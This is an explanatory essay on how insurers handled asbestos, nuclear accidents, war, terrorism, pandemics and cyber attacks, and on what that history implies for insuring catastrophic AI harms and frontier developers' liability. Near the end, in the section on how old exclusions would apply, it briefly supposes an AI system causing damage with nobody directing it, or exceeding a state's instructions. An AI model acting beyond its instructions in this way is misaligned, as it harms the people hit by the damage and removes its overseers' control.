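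In 1996 Lloyd's moved its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurer, Equitas. It wanted to end the lawsuits across the market and be finished with the old losses, according to FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* (1998). But the Names would still owe money if Equitas failed, and the claims kept growing. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that Equitas added £711 million to its reserves in 2000, bringing them to more than £9 billion. Equitas (2001) told the Names that its balance sheet had weakened and it faced greater uncertainty than ever.

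Equitas survived. A subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway, the American conglomerate, reinsured it in 2007, and a transfer in June 2009 ended the Names' liability under British law, according to Equitas.

Lloyd's began admitting companies as members in 1994, according to a speaker at a 1996 Society of Actuaries session. These members can lose no more than their capital, which protects investors but means that a loss on the scale of asbestos would reach policyholders and victims sooner. Under the old system, claimants could draw on the Names' houses and savings after the syndicates' money ran out.

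### What insurers changed

Insurers made two changes that matter for AI. They wrote asbestos exclusions into their liability policies, and they moved many kinds of liability coverage from occurrence to claims-made policies. A claims-made policy, now common for professional liability, covers claims made during the policy period, usually with a limit on how far back the harm can go.

An insurer that sells claims-made policies knows soon after the year ends roughly how many claims it faces, and it can raise the price or add an exclusion at the next renewal. This makes long-tail liability much easier to price, but it shifts most of the uncertainty back to the policyholder.

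In the earlier example, only a policy in force when the worker sued in 1985 could cover the claim, and that policy would have excluded asbestos, so the manufacturer would pay the whole $100,000. The D.C. Circuit refused to read this result into the old policies, but insurers can now write it into the contract.

### Slow AI harms and sudden ones

Some AI harms could also surface late. A hospital's diagnostic model might miss early cancers in one group of patients, and the error might go unnoticed until those patients fell ill years later. A drug that an AI system helped to design could have side effects that take years to appear. Code that a model wrote could contain a security flaw that attackers find only after thousands of companies have installed it. Children harmed by a chatbot might sue as adults, since many jurisdictions pause the time limit for suing until a child comes of age.

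If the developer held occurrence policies, a court might have to decide, as in Keene, whether the injury from a missed cancer happened when the hospital used the model, as the tumour grew or at diagnosis. Claims-made cover avoids that question, but an insurer could withdraw as soon as the first cases appeared.

AI claims filed years after the harm may also be harder to win than asbestos claims. Mesothelioma is strong evidence of asbestos exposure, but a delayed cancer diagnosis could have many explanations besides faulty software. Records of what the model advised would help, but they may not exist. As with asbestos, the number of claims would depend heavily on what courts count as an injury, which an insurer can't learn by testing the model.

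The comparison is much weaker for a sudden catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. Insurers had decades to pay asbestos claims. If insurers pay $100 billion in equal amounts over 50 years and earn 5 per cent a year on their reserves, they need only about $37 billion at the start. They can also raise prices on new policies while the old claims come in. In 2002, the most expensive year in RAND's estimates, insurers and defendants together spent only about $9 billion.

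Lawsuits over a sudden catastrophe would take years too, so insurers wouldn't have to pay every liability claim at once. But life and property claims would come due quickly, and insurers would have to reserve money for expected liability claims as soon as they could estimate them. An insurer can become insolvent when it records those reserves, long before a court orders it to pay.

Still, American insurers absorbed the $100 billion cost of asbestos and recovered, which counts against the claim that a large enough unpriced loss must destroy the industry. That cost is twice the $50 billion that Trout and colleagues sometimes give as the private market's limit for an AI catastrophe. In 2025, American property and casualty insurers made an underwriting gain of $67.92 billion, their best result in 19 years (Woleben and Zawacki, 2026).

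The insurance industry survived, but policy limits and bankruptcies left many victims with a small fraction of what they were owed. Insurance also did little to prevent the harm. Premiums in the 1950s and 1960s did not reflect the danger, so a manufacturer that protected its workers saved little on its insurance. Insurers understood the risk and withdrew only after the workers had inhaled the fibres.

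## Nuclear power: the accident insurers would cover only in part

Insurers sold asbestos cover for decades before they understood the liability they had taken on, but they had to decide in advance how much nuclear risk to cover. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private American companies run reactors, and the companies soon asked for liability limits of $50 million to $100 million. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959), Butler recalled that a $5 million limit had been "a big deal" at the time, and guessed that all the insurers in America and abroad would together have put up $20 million or less for any one risk.

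### Sixty million dollars against a possible seven billion

In March 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate of the harm a reactor accident might do. The experts who were willing to give a number put the yearly chance of a major accident at one large reactor between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A complete meltdown might hurt nobody, or might kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. Property damage could range from $500,000 to $7 billion. Butler admitted he didn't understand most of the report, and thought nobody knew the real odds or the real cost.

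For $7 billion of property damage, those odds imply an expected loss of between $7 and $70,000 a year for each reactor. An electricity company could easily afford even $70,000. But the two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, and at either premium an insurer would have collected almost none of the $7 billion if the accident came early. Claims might also arrive years after the accident, since leukaemia and other radiation illnesses can take that long to appear.

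A group of insurance executives studied the problem for the Commission and concluded that only pools could provide the cover needed. In a pool, many insurers each take a fixed share of every policy. One pool wrote to every shareholder-owned liability insurer in a standard industry directory and asked each to commit at least $25,000 per risk. By 1959 it had 141 members, and a second pool, made up of mutual insurers (which are owned by their policyholders), had 105. Together the pools offered $60 million per reactor site, less than 1 per cent of the $7 billion. Reinsurers supplied about 30 per cent of the $60 million, so the average member stood to lose about $170,000 per site.

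Insurers had previously formed pools for risks they didn't want to keep, and those pools lost money. The nuclear pools therefore required members to give the pool all their liability business on reactors and other high-hazard sites, so that no member could keep the safe plants and pass on the dangerous ones.

### Why ordinary policies exclude nuclear damage

The pools could limit their members' losses only if the same accident did not also produce claims on the members' other policies. Without exclusions, a meltdown might have led to claims on the liability policies of dozens of the reactor's suppliers, and on the home and car policies of everyone living nearby. In 1958 insurers began adding nuclear exclusions to ordinary liability policies. Reinsurers put the same exclusions in their own contracts, so an insurer that left them out would probably have had no reinsurance for a nuclear claim.

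A decade later, McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* found nuclear exclusions in almost every kind of property and liability policy, including plate glass. Unlike the asbestos exclusions, which insurers wrote to escape a risk, these helped the nuclear pools get reinsurance. Reinsurers were willing to back the pools once they knew that they had no hidden nuclear exposure in ordinary policies, and foreign reinsurers came to supply about a third of the pools' capacity. Insurers are now writing AI exclusions, but so far there is no pool to cover the risk they exclude.

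### A $100 billion accident under the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, it did so because it wanted money to be available for victims and feared that the cost of insuring against extraordinary liability would thwart nuclear power. Large reactors had to carry the full $60 million of private insurance. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped everyone's combined liability at $560 million, or 8 per cent of the $7 billion.

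For large reactors, a charge on the whole industry has since replaced the government's $500 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement. Each plant site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers offer. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 participating reactors pay a retrospective premium, charged only after an accident. The premium is the same for every reactor, up to about $158 million, and a 5 per cent surcharge can raise it to $165.9 million. Together, the site's insurance and the premiums with the surcharge provide up to about $16.3 billion. Above this cap the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The Act does not specify where that money would come from.

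Suppose an accident at one reactor does $100 billion of damage to the public.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on the plant site | The insurance pool | $0.5bn |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators of all 95 reactors, $158 million for each reactor | $15.0bn |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same operators, $7.9 million for each reactor | $0.8bn |
| Above the cap | Taxpayers if Congress agrees, otherwise the victims | $83.7bn |

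Without help from Congress, victims would receive about 16 cents for each dollar of damage. Collecting the operators' share would take more than six years, because operators have to pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, or $2.3 billion a year across all reactors. The company that caused the accident would pay $165.9 million for its reactor, or 0.17 per cent of the damage, and companies uninvolved in the accident would pay the same amount per reactor.

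The liability cap rises if several reactors fail. The Congressional Research Service calculates a cap of $47.8 billion for an accident in which three reactors at one site release radiation. If that accident caused $100 billion in damage, $52.2 billion would be left for Congress or the victims to cover.

Private insurers offered $60 million of cover in 1957, worth nearly $700 million in today's money, and they now offer less than that despite nearly 70 years with few claims. Large plants must buy all the cover available, so weak demand can't explain the decline. But insurers may have felt less pressure to offer more once the operators' layer existed. This record is discouraging for AI insurers who expect limits to rise as experience accumulates.

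### What Three Mile Island and Fukushima cost

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the claims that followed. The insurance pools had $140 million available as the first layer of coverage. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had reached about $71 million, roughly half of the first layer.

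No American accident has exceeded that layer, so the Act has worked well only for accidents that private insurers could have covered without it. It has never required operators to pay the $15 billion or Congress to decide who pays for losses above the cap.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japanese law did not cap the liability of the plant's owner, TEPCO. By April 2025 the company had paid about ¥11.55 trillion in compensation, including decontamination costs, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). A pre-accident indemnity contract with the government provided ¥188.9 billion, less than 2 per cent of that sum.

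Nearly all the rest came from a state-backed fund created after the accident. The fund had provided TEPCO with more than ¥11.4 trillion by November 2025, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2025). TEPCO calls the money grants, but Japan's Board of Audit described it as interest-free loans, which the company is repaying. TEPCO estimated the total cost, including work on the ruined plant, at ¥22 trillion, or about $150 billion (Claims Journal, 2022).

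Victims of Fukushima have received several times what the American cap for one reactor would have provided. This was possible because the government advanced the money and the company could go on selling electricity for decades to pay it back. Unlimited liability alone would not have been enough.

### How large is the subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay for damage above it. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims an assured source of money and has cost taxpayers little.

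The subsidy is roughly the damage above the cap multiplied by the chance of an accident. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a $100 billion accident, the uncovered $83.7 billion amounts to a subsidy of $837,000 per reactor per year. At 1 in a billion, the subsidy is $84. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years combined, with two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That suggests higher odds, nearer 1 in 10,000, and a subsidy of about $8.4 million, although American reactors may be safer than average.

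Private insurers would charge far more than the expected loss, because they would need capital for the whole $83.7 billion. If investors wanted the 10 per cent return assumed earlier for the shared-model policies, the cover would cost about $7.7 billion a year, or around $80 million per reactor. By comparison, the average premium for the first layer at a single-reactor site is $1.1 million. The government can promise help much more cheaply because it sets no money aside, but this also makes the promise look free until someone claims. The government could recover some of the cost by charging an indemnity fee in advance.

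The estimate runs from $84 to $80 million per reactor per year, depending on the odds and on whether it includes the cost of capital. Both sides agree that the cap matters. The campaign group NIRS argues that private companies would never have built reactors without it, and the industry considers the limits a prerequisite for building new ones. Investors are nervous even with the Act in place. In July 2026 a $40 billion plan for Japan to finance reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because the lenders feared liability for a meltdown, according to a Financial Times story reposted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had assured the lenders, though not in writing, that they would owe nothing.

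### Trout's plan for AI developers

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the law should treat frontier AI developers much as it treats nuclear reactor operators. His plan covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have caused one. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or whether biological weapons or critical infrastructure were involved.

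Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. It would also be exclusive, so only the developer would be liable, not, for example, a business that had used its model. Exclusive liability reduces litigation and stops one event from drawing on many companies' policies at once. Price-Anderson gets a similar result by extending the plant's insurance to anyone who might be liable, such as, in Butler's example, the owner of an aeroplane that crashes into a reactor.

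Finally, Trout would cap the developer's liability and make it buy insurance. He points out that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap need not make it more careless. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in assets. Under unlimited liability without insurance, it has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $30 billion or $50 billion. If the law caps liability at $50 billion and requires insurance for all of it, the premium also reflects the $20 billion that the developer couldn't pay itself. Trout thinks raising a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less work without making them more careful.

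He also expects compulsory insurance to correct a bias in which developers succeed. The leading developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, but a premium would be a definite cost to them now, whatever their founders believe.

Trout hopes AI insurers would act partly as regulators. They would have to study how accidents might happen, since they have no record of claims. They would also need to pool their capacity, so that none could win customers by skipping inspections. The nuclear pool sends engineers to inspect plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual that insures the plants themselves, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. When one utility's chief executive ignored the institute's warnings, it sent them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to his removal.

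### Reactors and AI models

The money is harder to raise for AI. A $200 billion cap would be ten times the $20 billion that Trout later estimated one company could insure. For reactors, the other operators supply most of the money, and Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual for frontier developers. But the operators of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, while five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount. To cover the $180 billion between one company's insurance and the cap, they would have to pay $36 billion each.

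Such a mutual also needs its other members to stay solvent when one has an accident. Radiation from one plant does not damage a reactor in another state, but public alarm can lead to them all being shut down, as when Japan shut all its reactors in the year or so after Fukushima. AI developers use similar methods and sell to the same customers, so a catastrophe at one could easily cut the income of the rest.

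A reactor holds a fixed amount of radioactive material at a known place, which gave the experts of 1957 some basis for estimating a worst case, but an engineered pathogen can spread from person to person, and attackers can use a stolen model anywhere. Although radiation is easy to detect, the property insurers found it hard to tell whether a nuclear fault had caused an explosion at a plant or the explosion had caused the fault, so they covered both in one policy. It would be harder to decide whether an AI model caused a blackout, or whether a failed attack "easily could have" become a catastrophe.

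The difference that seems to me most damaging to Trout's plan is what happens to the operator's own property.

A meltdown destroys a reactor worth billions of dollars, so its owner has a strong reason to prevent one whatever the liability cap. A model that helps someone make a pathogen still works afterwards, and its developer could go on selling it unless customers or the government objected. NEIL's safety work also depends on owners' having their own plants to lose. AM Best reports that NEIL employs nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses, but the losses it insures are mainly damage to members' own plants and the resulting business interruption. An AI mutual would insure harm to strangers, which its members have less reason to prevent.

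Reactor operators also need a licence from a regulator, the NRC, which can refuse it. The NRC inspected the same plants that insurers covered, and operators heeded the institute's warnings partly because the NRC received them, so it is difficult to know how much of the plants' safety record is due to insurers. Frontier developers need no comparable licence. In Trout's favour, the pools sold their first policy in March 1957, before Price-Anderson existed and with almost no accident data, so insurers can start before a regulator is mature.

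Even the strict liability he borrows is less settled than it sounds. Operators waive most of their defences only after a severe release of radiation. *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a split among the appeals courts over other cases. Three protect companies that followed federal safety rules, while a fourth lets victims sue under state law anyway. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the split in May 2026. Courts can offer that protection only where detailed federal rules exist, and AI developers have no equivalent rules to follow.

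New reactor designs already fit the Act badly. Its second layer applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance and owe no retrospective premiums. In 2021 the NRC advised Congress to extend the Act by only 10 years, mainly because such designs were on the way, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress later extended it by 40 years. Frontier models change much faster than reactors, so any statutory threshold for them would need revising far more often.

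## War, terrorism and pandemics: losses insurers excluded

Besides nuclear accidents, insurers have excluded war, terrorism, viruses and some cyber attacks from ordinary policies, in most cases soon after an event showed them how much they might owe. Some of this cover returned within a few years at extra cost, and some hasn't returned. Many of the exclusions would also apply to an AI disaster, although their drafters had bombings, influenza or Russian hackers in mind.

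### War, on land and at sea

War losses are hard to insure because an enemy chooses where to strike and adapts to the defences, which makes past losses a poor guide to future ones. Bombing can also hit a city where one insurer may have sold thousands of policies, and nobody can say how large the loss from a war might be. The bombing of Spanish cities persuaded British insurers of these problems, and in 1937 they agreed to stop covering war damage to property on land. During the Second World War, the British government covered such damage through a compulsory scheme, funded partly by charges on property owners.

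In 1970, members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked a Pan American jumbo jet after it left Amsterdam and blew it up in Cairo once the passengers were off. The airline's ordinary insurers refused to pay for the $24 million aircraft because their policies excluded war, warlike operations and insurrection. In *Pan American World Airways v. Aetna* (1974), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered them to pay. It held that only governments, or bodies that act like governments, wage war, and that insurers who want a broader exclusion must write it clearly.

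Shipowners can still buy war cover, though not always cheaply. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Within two days, several of the mutual clubs that insure most of the world's shipping gave 72 hours' notice that they were cancelling some war cover in the Gulf. They did so because their reinsurers had withdrawn, according to *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit* (Schuler, 2026). The clubs kept their main mutual cover in place.

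Insurers kept selling war cover for ships' hulls throughout the conflict. *Quills and conflict* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the price of cover for passing through the strait rose from 0.25–0.5 per cent of a ship's value to as much as 10 per cent, or $10 million for a $100 million tanker, before falling to 1–3 per cent. Each policy lasted three to seven days, and insurers wanted to set the price only six hours before sailing. In June a group of insurers formed a consortium to offer more cover, as *Launch of new marine war risk consortium* (Lloyd's, 2026) announced. By September the conflict had cost marine insurers about $2 billion, according to *Marine insurers count $2bn bill* (Sellers, 2026).

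Insurers could sell this cover because they risked little on any one voyage and could change the price every few days. Owners could also keep their ships in port, and most did. But a large exposure still built up. In June about 1,150 cargo ships, worth $125 billion with their cargo, were trapped in the Gulf. If they stay there long enough, insurers may have to treat many of them as total losses. The $125 billion is more than insurers paid for all the world's natural catastrophes in 2025, though not all of it has war cover.

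### Terrorism after 11 September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. A scenario in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a statement for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), suggests the attacks cost them about $50 billion in 2013 dollars. Insurers mostly didn't invoke their war exclusions, which the Pan American ruling had made a weak defence against claims for attacks by a group like al-Qaeda.

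The largest dispute was over whether the attacks counted as one "occurrence" or two. Larry Silverstein had leased the World Trade Center seven weeks earlier, with about $3.5 billion of property cover for each occurrence. He argued that two aircraft made two occurrences, worth $7 billion. The insurers had not yet issued most of the final policies, so the answer depended on which draft each insurer had agreed to. Juries decided that some insurers had accepted a definition that made the attacks one occurrence and others had not, so Silverstein could recover at most about $4.6 billion. The same dispute could arise if one faulty AI model caused harm in many places.

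By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had let insurers exclude terrorism from commercial policies. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage and commits the government to sharing the largest losses.

The Treasury must first certify that an event was an act of terrorism. If insured losses exceed $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of the premiums it earned on eligible types of policy the year before. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither insurers nor the government owes any more.

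The government also gets some of its money back. If insurers end up bearing less than about $53 billion or the whole loss, whichever is smaller, the Treasury must collect 140 per cent of the shortfall through surcharges on commercial policies. If the insurers affected by an attack had earned $100 billion in eligible premiums, for example, their combined deductible would be $20 billion.

| | $50bn attack | $100bn attack | $240bn attack |
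|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $26bn | $36bn | $36bn |
| Government pays | $24bn | $64bn | $64bn |
| Nobody pays | Nothing | Nothing | $140bn |
| Policyholders later repay the government | $33.6bn | $23.8bn | $23.8bn |

After a $50 billion attack, policyholders would repay more than the government had spent, so federal support at that size works like a loan. It becomes a subsidy only for much larger attacks, and the $100 billion cap limits that subsidy. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that would cause roughly the $240 billion of damage shown in the last column, although ordinary policies would exclude much of it.

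Terrorism cover is now generally available and affordable, according to the Treasury. Insurers also bear more of the risk than in 2003, when their deductible started at 7 per cent of premiums. But the GAO still expects that many insurers would limit their cover or leave some markets if the programme ended, so the market still depends on government support after more than two decades of recovery.

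The federal terrorism insurance programme is also untested. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the Treasury has never certified an attack. An insurance trade association told Hemenway that the programme had run "at virtually no cost to taxpayers", which is true but reflects the absence of attacks more than the programme's design. The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026), and the Senate passed its own version on 28 September. Congress still has to reconcile the two.

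### COVID-19 and the virus exclusion

SARS, a respiratory disease, spread from China in 2003, and hotels across Asia lost guests. The hotel group Mandarin Oriental collected $16 million from its insurers for lost business. In 2006 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for loss caused by "any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" capable of causing illness. Many insurers added it to their commercial property policies.

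Commercial property policies often include business-interruption cover, which replaces lost income when damage forces a business to close. In March 2020, governments closed restaurants, shops and theatres to slow the spread of COVID-19. American businesses filed more than 2,000 lawsuits against insurers that refused to pay.

Insurers won most of the lawsuits over pandemic business losses, partly because of the virus exclusion. The standard policy also requires "direct physical loss of or damage to" property, and most courts held that a virus in the air or an order to close caused neither. Some businesses therefore lost even though their policies had no virus exclusion.

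Two rulings by the North Carolina Supreme Court in December 2024 show the effect of a virus exclusion by itself. In *North State Deli v. Cincinnati Insurance*, the court ruled for restaurants that had lost the use of their dining rooms, because this was a direct physical loss and their policies contained no virus exclusion. On the same day, it ruled against Cato, a clothing retailer with a similar claim, because Cato's policy excluded contamination by viruses.

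Some British business-interruption policies had extensions that covered losses without property damage, for example if someone caught a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, brought a test case over 21 sample policy wordings. Insurers argued that the national lockdown would have closed each business even if nobody within 25 miles had caught COVID-19.

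The UK Supreme Court rejected this in January 2021, in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance*. It reasoned that every case of the disease had helped cause the lockdown, so one case within the 25 miles was enough. British insurers expected to pay about £2 billion in business-interruption claims for 2020. Most British businesses still recovered nothing, because the basic policy, like its American counterpart, covered only property damage.

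COVID-19 had cost insurers worldwide about $44 billion by early 2022, according to the broker Howden. They would have owed far more without their exclusion clauses. In 2020 the main American insurers' association estimated that businesses with 100 employees or fewer were losing $255 billion to $431 billion a month, while the surplus of all American home, car and business insurers was about $800 billion. The association was arguing against making insurers pay, so it had a reason to choose high numbers. But even losses at the lower figure would have exhausted the surplus in just over three months, and reinsurance could have done little to help when countries around the world were closing businesses at once.

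### NotPetya and the meaning of "warlike"

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It disabled about 40,000 computers at the drug maker Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. In February 2018, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military.

Merck claimed on its property policies, which covered all risks they did not exclude. Its insurers cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. They argued that Merck's loss resulted from Russia's hostile action against Ukraine.

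In *Merck v. ACE American Insurance* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court held that the war exclusion applied only if military action was involved. It did not apply to malware that reached the drug company Merck through accounting software, regardless of who wrote the malware. The judges relied partly on the Pan American case and noted that courts had never applied such a clause to anything like a cyberattack. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

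NotPetya caused more than $3 billion in insured losses, according to Property Claim Services, which estimates insurers' catastrophe losses. Most of these losses fell on property policies that did not mention malware, so this was silent cover, as in the asbestos cases. Many property insurers have since excluded cyber losses.

In August 2022, before the appeal was decided, Lloyd's told its insurers that cyber policies starting from 31 March 2023 must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. The exclusion must also explain how the insurer and the customer will decide whether a state was responsible. Under the market's early model clauses, they would first consider whether the government of the country where the damaged computers were located had blamed a state.

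A repeat of NotPetya would probably be covered in most places under such a clause. The original attack badly damaged Merck, but the United States kept functioning. In Ukraine, where the malware hit banks, ministries and the airport, the insurer would have a much stronger case for refusing to pay.

### Which cover came back

Insurers resumed covering terrorism in large part because the government promised to share the losses, but doing the same for pandemics would have been harder. In May 2020 members of Congress proposed a Pandemic Risk Insurance Act modelled on the terrorism programme. The government would have paid 95 per cent of losses above the insurers' deductibles, up to an annual limit of $750 billion, compared with $100 billion for terrorism. The insurance industry's trade groups opposed the bill, and Congress never passed it.

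A terrorist attack destroys buildings in one or two places, so premiums from the rest of the country can help pay for the damage. A pandemic reduces the income of nearly every business at once, including those whose premiums would have paid the claims. Private insurers cover war at sea and most cyber attacks without a federal guarantee, but they limit their risk by setting prices for war cover a few days at a time and by excluding cyber attacks that could disable a country.

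Demand also mattered. Lenders would not finance a large building without terrorism cover, but few businesses wanted pandemic insurance before they needed it. In 2018 the broker Marsh and the reinsurer Munich Re launched a pandemic policy called PathogenRX and found almost no buyers.

These episodes suggest that insurers and governments could restore cover for an AI disaster that damages one region or one kind of business, though this might require a federal guarantee. They offer much less hope of cover for an AI-assisted pandemic or a failure that stops businesses everywhere at once. A federal guarantee would also need better estimates of the possible losses, and the terrorism programme offers a useful model for producing them.

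Each year the Treasury gives insurers a detailed attack scenario and asks what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They estimate that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and they think scenarios would be worth having even if the loss estimates were rough. That seems right for planning, but to set a price, insurers also need an estimate of how likely each scenario is.

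### How the old exclusions would apply to AI

Some exclusions depend on what causes the damage, such as a virus or radiation, and apply just as well when an AI system contributed to that damage. Others depend on who acted and why, such as a government at war or a terrorist trying to change policy. This second kind is much harder to apply to AI, because a commercial model may have done part of the work or an AI system may have acted without anyone's instructions.

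A pandemic that someone started with help from a frontier model would be the simplest case for property insurers, because the standard exclusion applies to "any virus", whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. A business might argue that the attacker or the model's failed safeguards were the real cause of its loss. Businesses made a similar argument in 2020, when they blamed government orders rather than the virus for their losses, and most courts rejected it.

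Federal terrorism cover would not restore these claims. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on roughly the same terms as the rest of the policy, so a virus exclusion still applies after the Treasury certifies an attack. Workers' compensation is the main exception, because state laws don't let insurers exclude terrorism or disease from it. Employees would still have to show that they caught the virus at work.

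Claims against the developer would raise different problems. Many liability policies now exclude injury arising from the transmission of a communicable disease, and American courts usually read "arising from" broadly. But insurers wrote these clauses with hotels, care homes and cruise ships in mind, and some exclusions list failures such as poor supervision of infected staff. The developer would argue that its alleged mistake was releasing an unsafe model, not exposing anyone to a disease. If the attacker had used the model to make a nerve agent instead, the disease exclusion wouldn't apply, and the insurer would have to rely on a pollution exclusion. Courts disagree about whether pollution exclusions cover more than ordinary industrial pollution.

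Suppose a state's intelligence service uses a commercial model to write malware, and the malware spreads to hospitals in many countries. An old war exclusion like the one in Merck's policies would probably not apply. The newer cyber clauses might, but only if the attack was serious enough to impair a country and someone could attribute it to a state. The hospitals would need money before attribution was settled. Governments took about eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and a government may prefer not to name the attacker at all.

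The US terrorism insurance programme might not cover cyber attacks. According to the GAO, the Treasury could find it hard to certify a cyber attack as terrorism because the attack may not be violent or dangerous, the attackers may not be trying to coerce the public or the government, and the damage may occur outside the United States. The GAO has asked federal agencies since 2022 to assess whether catastrophic cyber attacks need their own insurance programme, but the agencies had not finished by spring 2025.

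If an AI system did the same damage with nobody directing it, neither kind of clause would apply, because nobody would have gone to war and there would be no terrorist with a political aim. The exclusion for state-backed attacks would fail for the same reason, unless the system was working for a state when it exceeded its instructions. An insurer with no other exclusion could owe the full limit on every policy, and the government would not have to reimburse it.

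The wording is least certain for infrastructure failures. Cyber policies commonly exclude losses from the failure of electricity, telecommunications or internet services that the policyholder does not control, but many cover losses when a company's own technology supplier fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Although this was not an attack, the analytics firm CyberCube estimated that cyber insurers would owe $400 million to $1.5 billion. Many policies paid only after the first eight to twelve hours of disruption, which kept the total down.

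A frontier developer whose model runs inside thousands of companies could count as either a technology supplier or infrastructure. A customer would call it a supplier because it has a contract and pays a monthly bill. An insurer facing claims from all those companies would call it infrastructure, but most policies of this kind list the particular services that their infrastructure exclusion covers, and courts usually resolve doubts about an exclusion in the customer's favour. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of AI model providers explicitly, at least for now, because they consider the accumulated risk uninsurable. Their advice suggests that existing exclusions don't clearly cover these failures.

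## The cover AI developers could buy in 2026

Most of the cover that insurers provided for AI in 2026 was still silent, from ordinary policies that don't mention it.

### How much cover is silent

PYMNTS reports an estimate by Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), that silent cover makes up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026, attributes the figure to the broker Aon. Three people from Aon contributed to AIUC's report, so the two articles probably cite the same estimate.

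The exact number deserves little weight, because insurers can't easily count cover they never recorded. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, it acknowledged that most answers were based on opinion, since insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. AIUC and Aon also earn money from the alternative to silent cover, AIUC by selling it and Aon by arranging it. But the general claim is plausible, because policies written specifically for AI are still new and small.

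Silent cover is patchy as well as unpriced. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reproduces a chart of 14 kinds of AI loss and eight types of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, the chart marks 13 as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. These counts make cover look scarcer than it is, because a company usually holds several policies and needs only one of them to pay. For example, product liability insurance can cover an injury caused by a defective AI system even if the company's cyber policy doesn't. But the chart also shows some AI losses that no type of policy covers.

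### What the new exclusions remove

Since January 2026, Verisk, the parent company of the Insurance Services Office, has offered insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover bodily injury and property damage in one part and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, in another.

The broadest form, CG 40 47, applies to both parts of the policy. It excludes any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, according to the text in PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025). CG 40 48, printed in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), uses the same phrase but applies only to the second part. A company with CG 40 48 on its policy would still be covered if its chatbot's instructions caused a fire, but not if the chatbot defamed someone.

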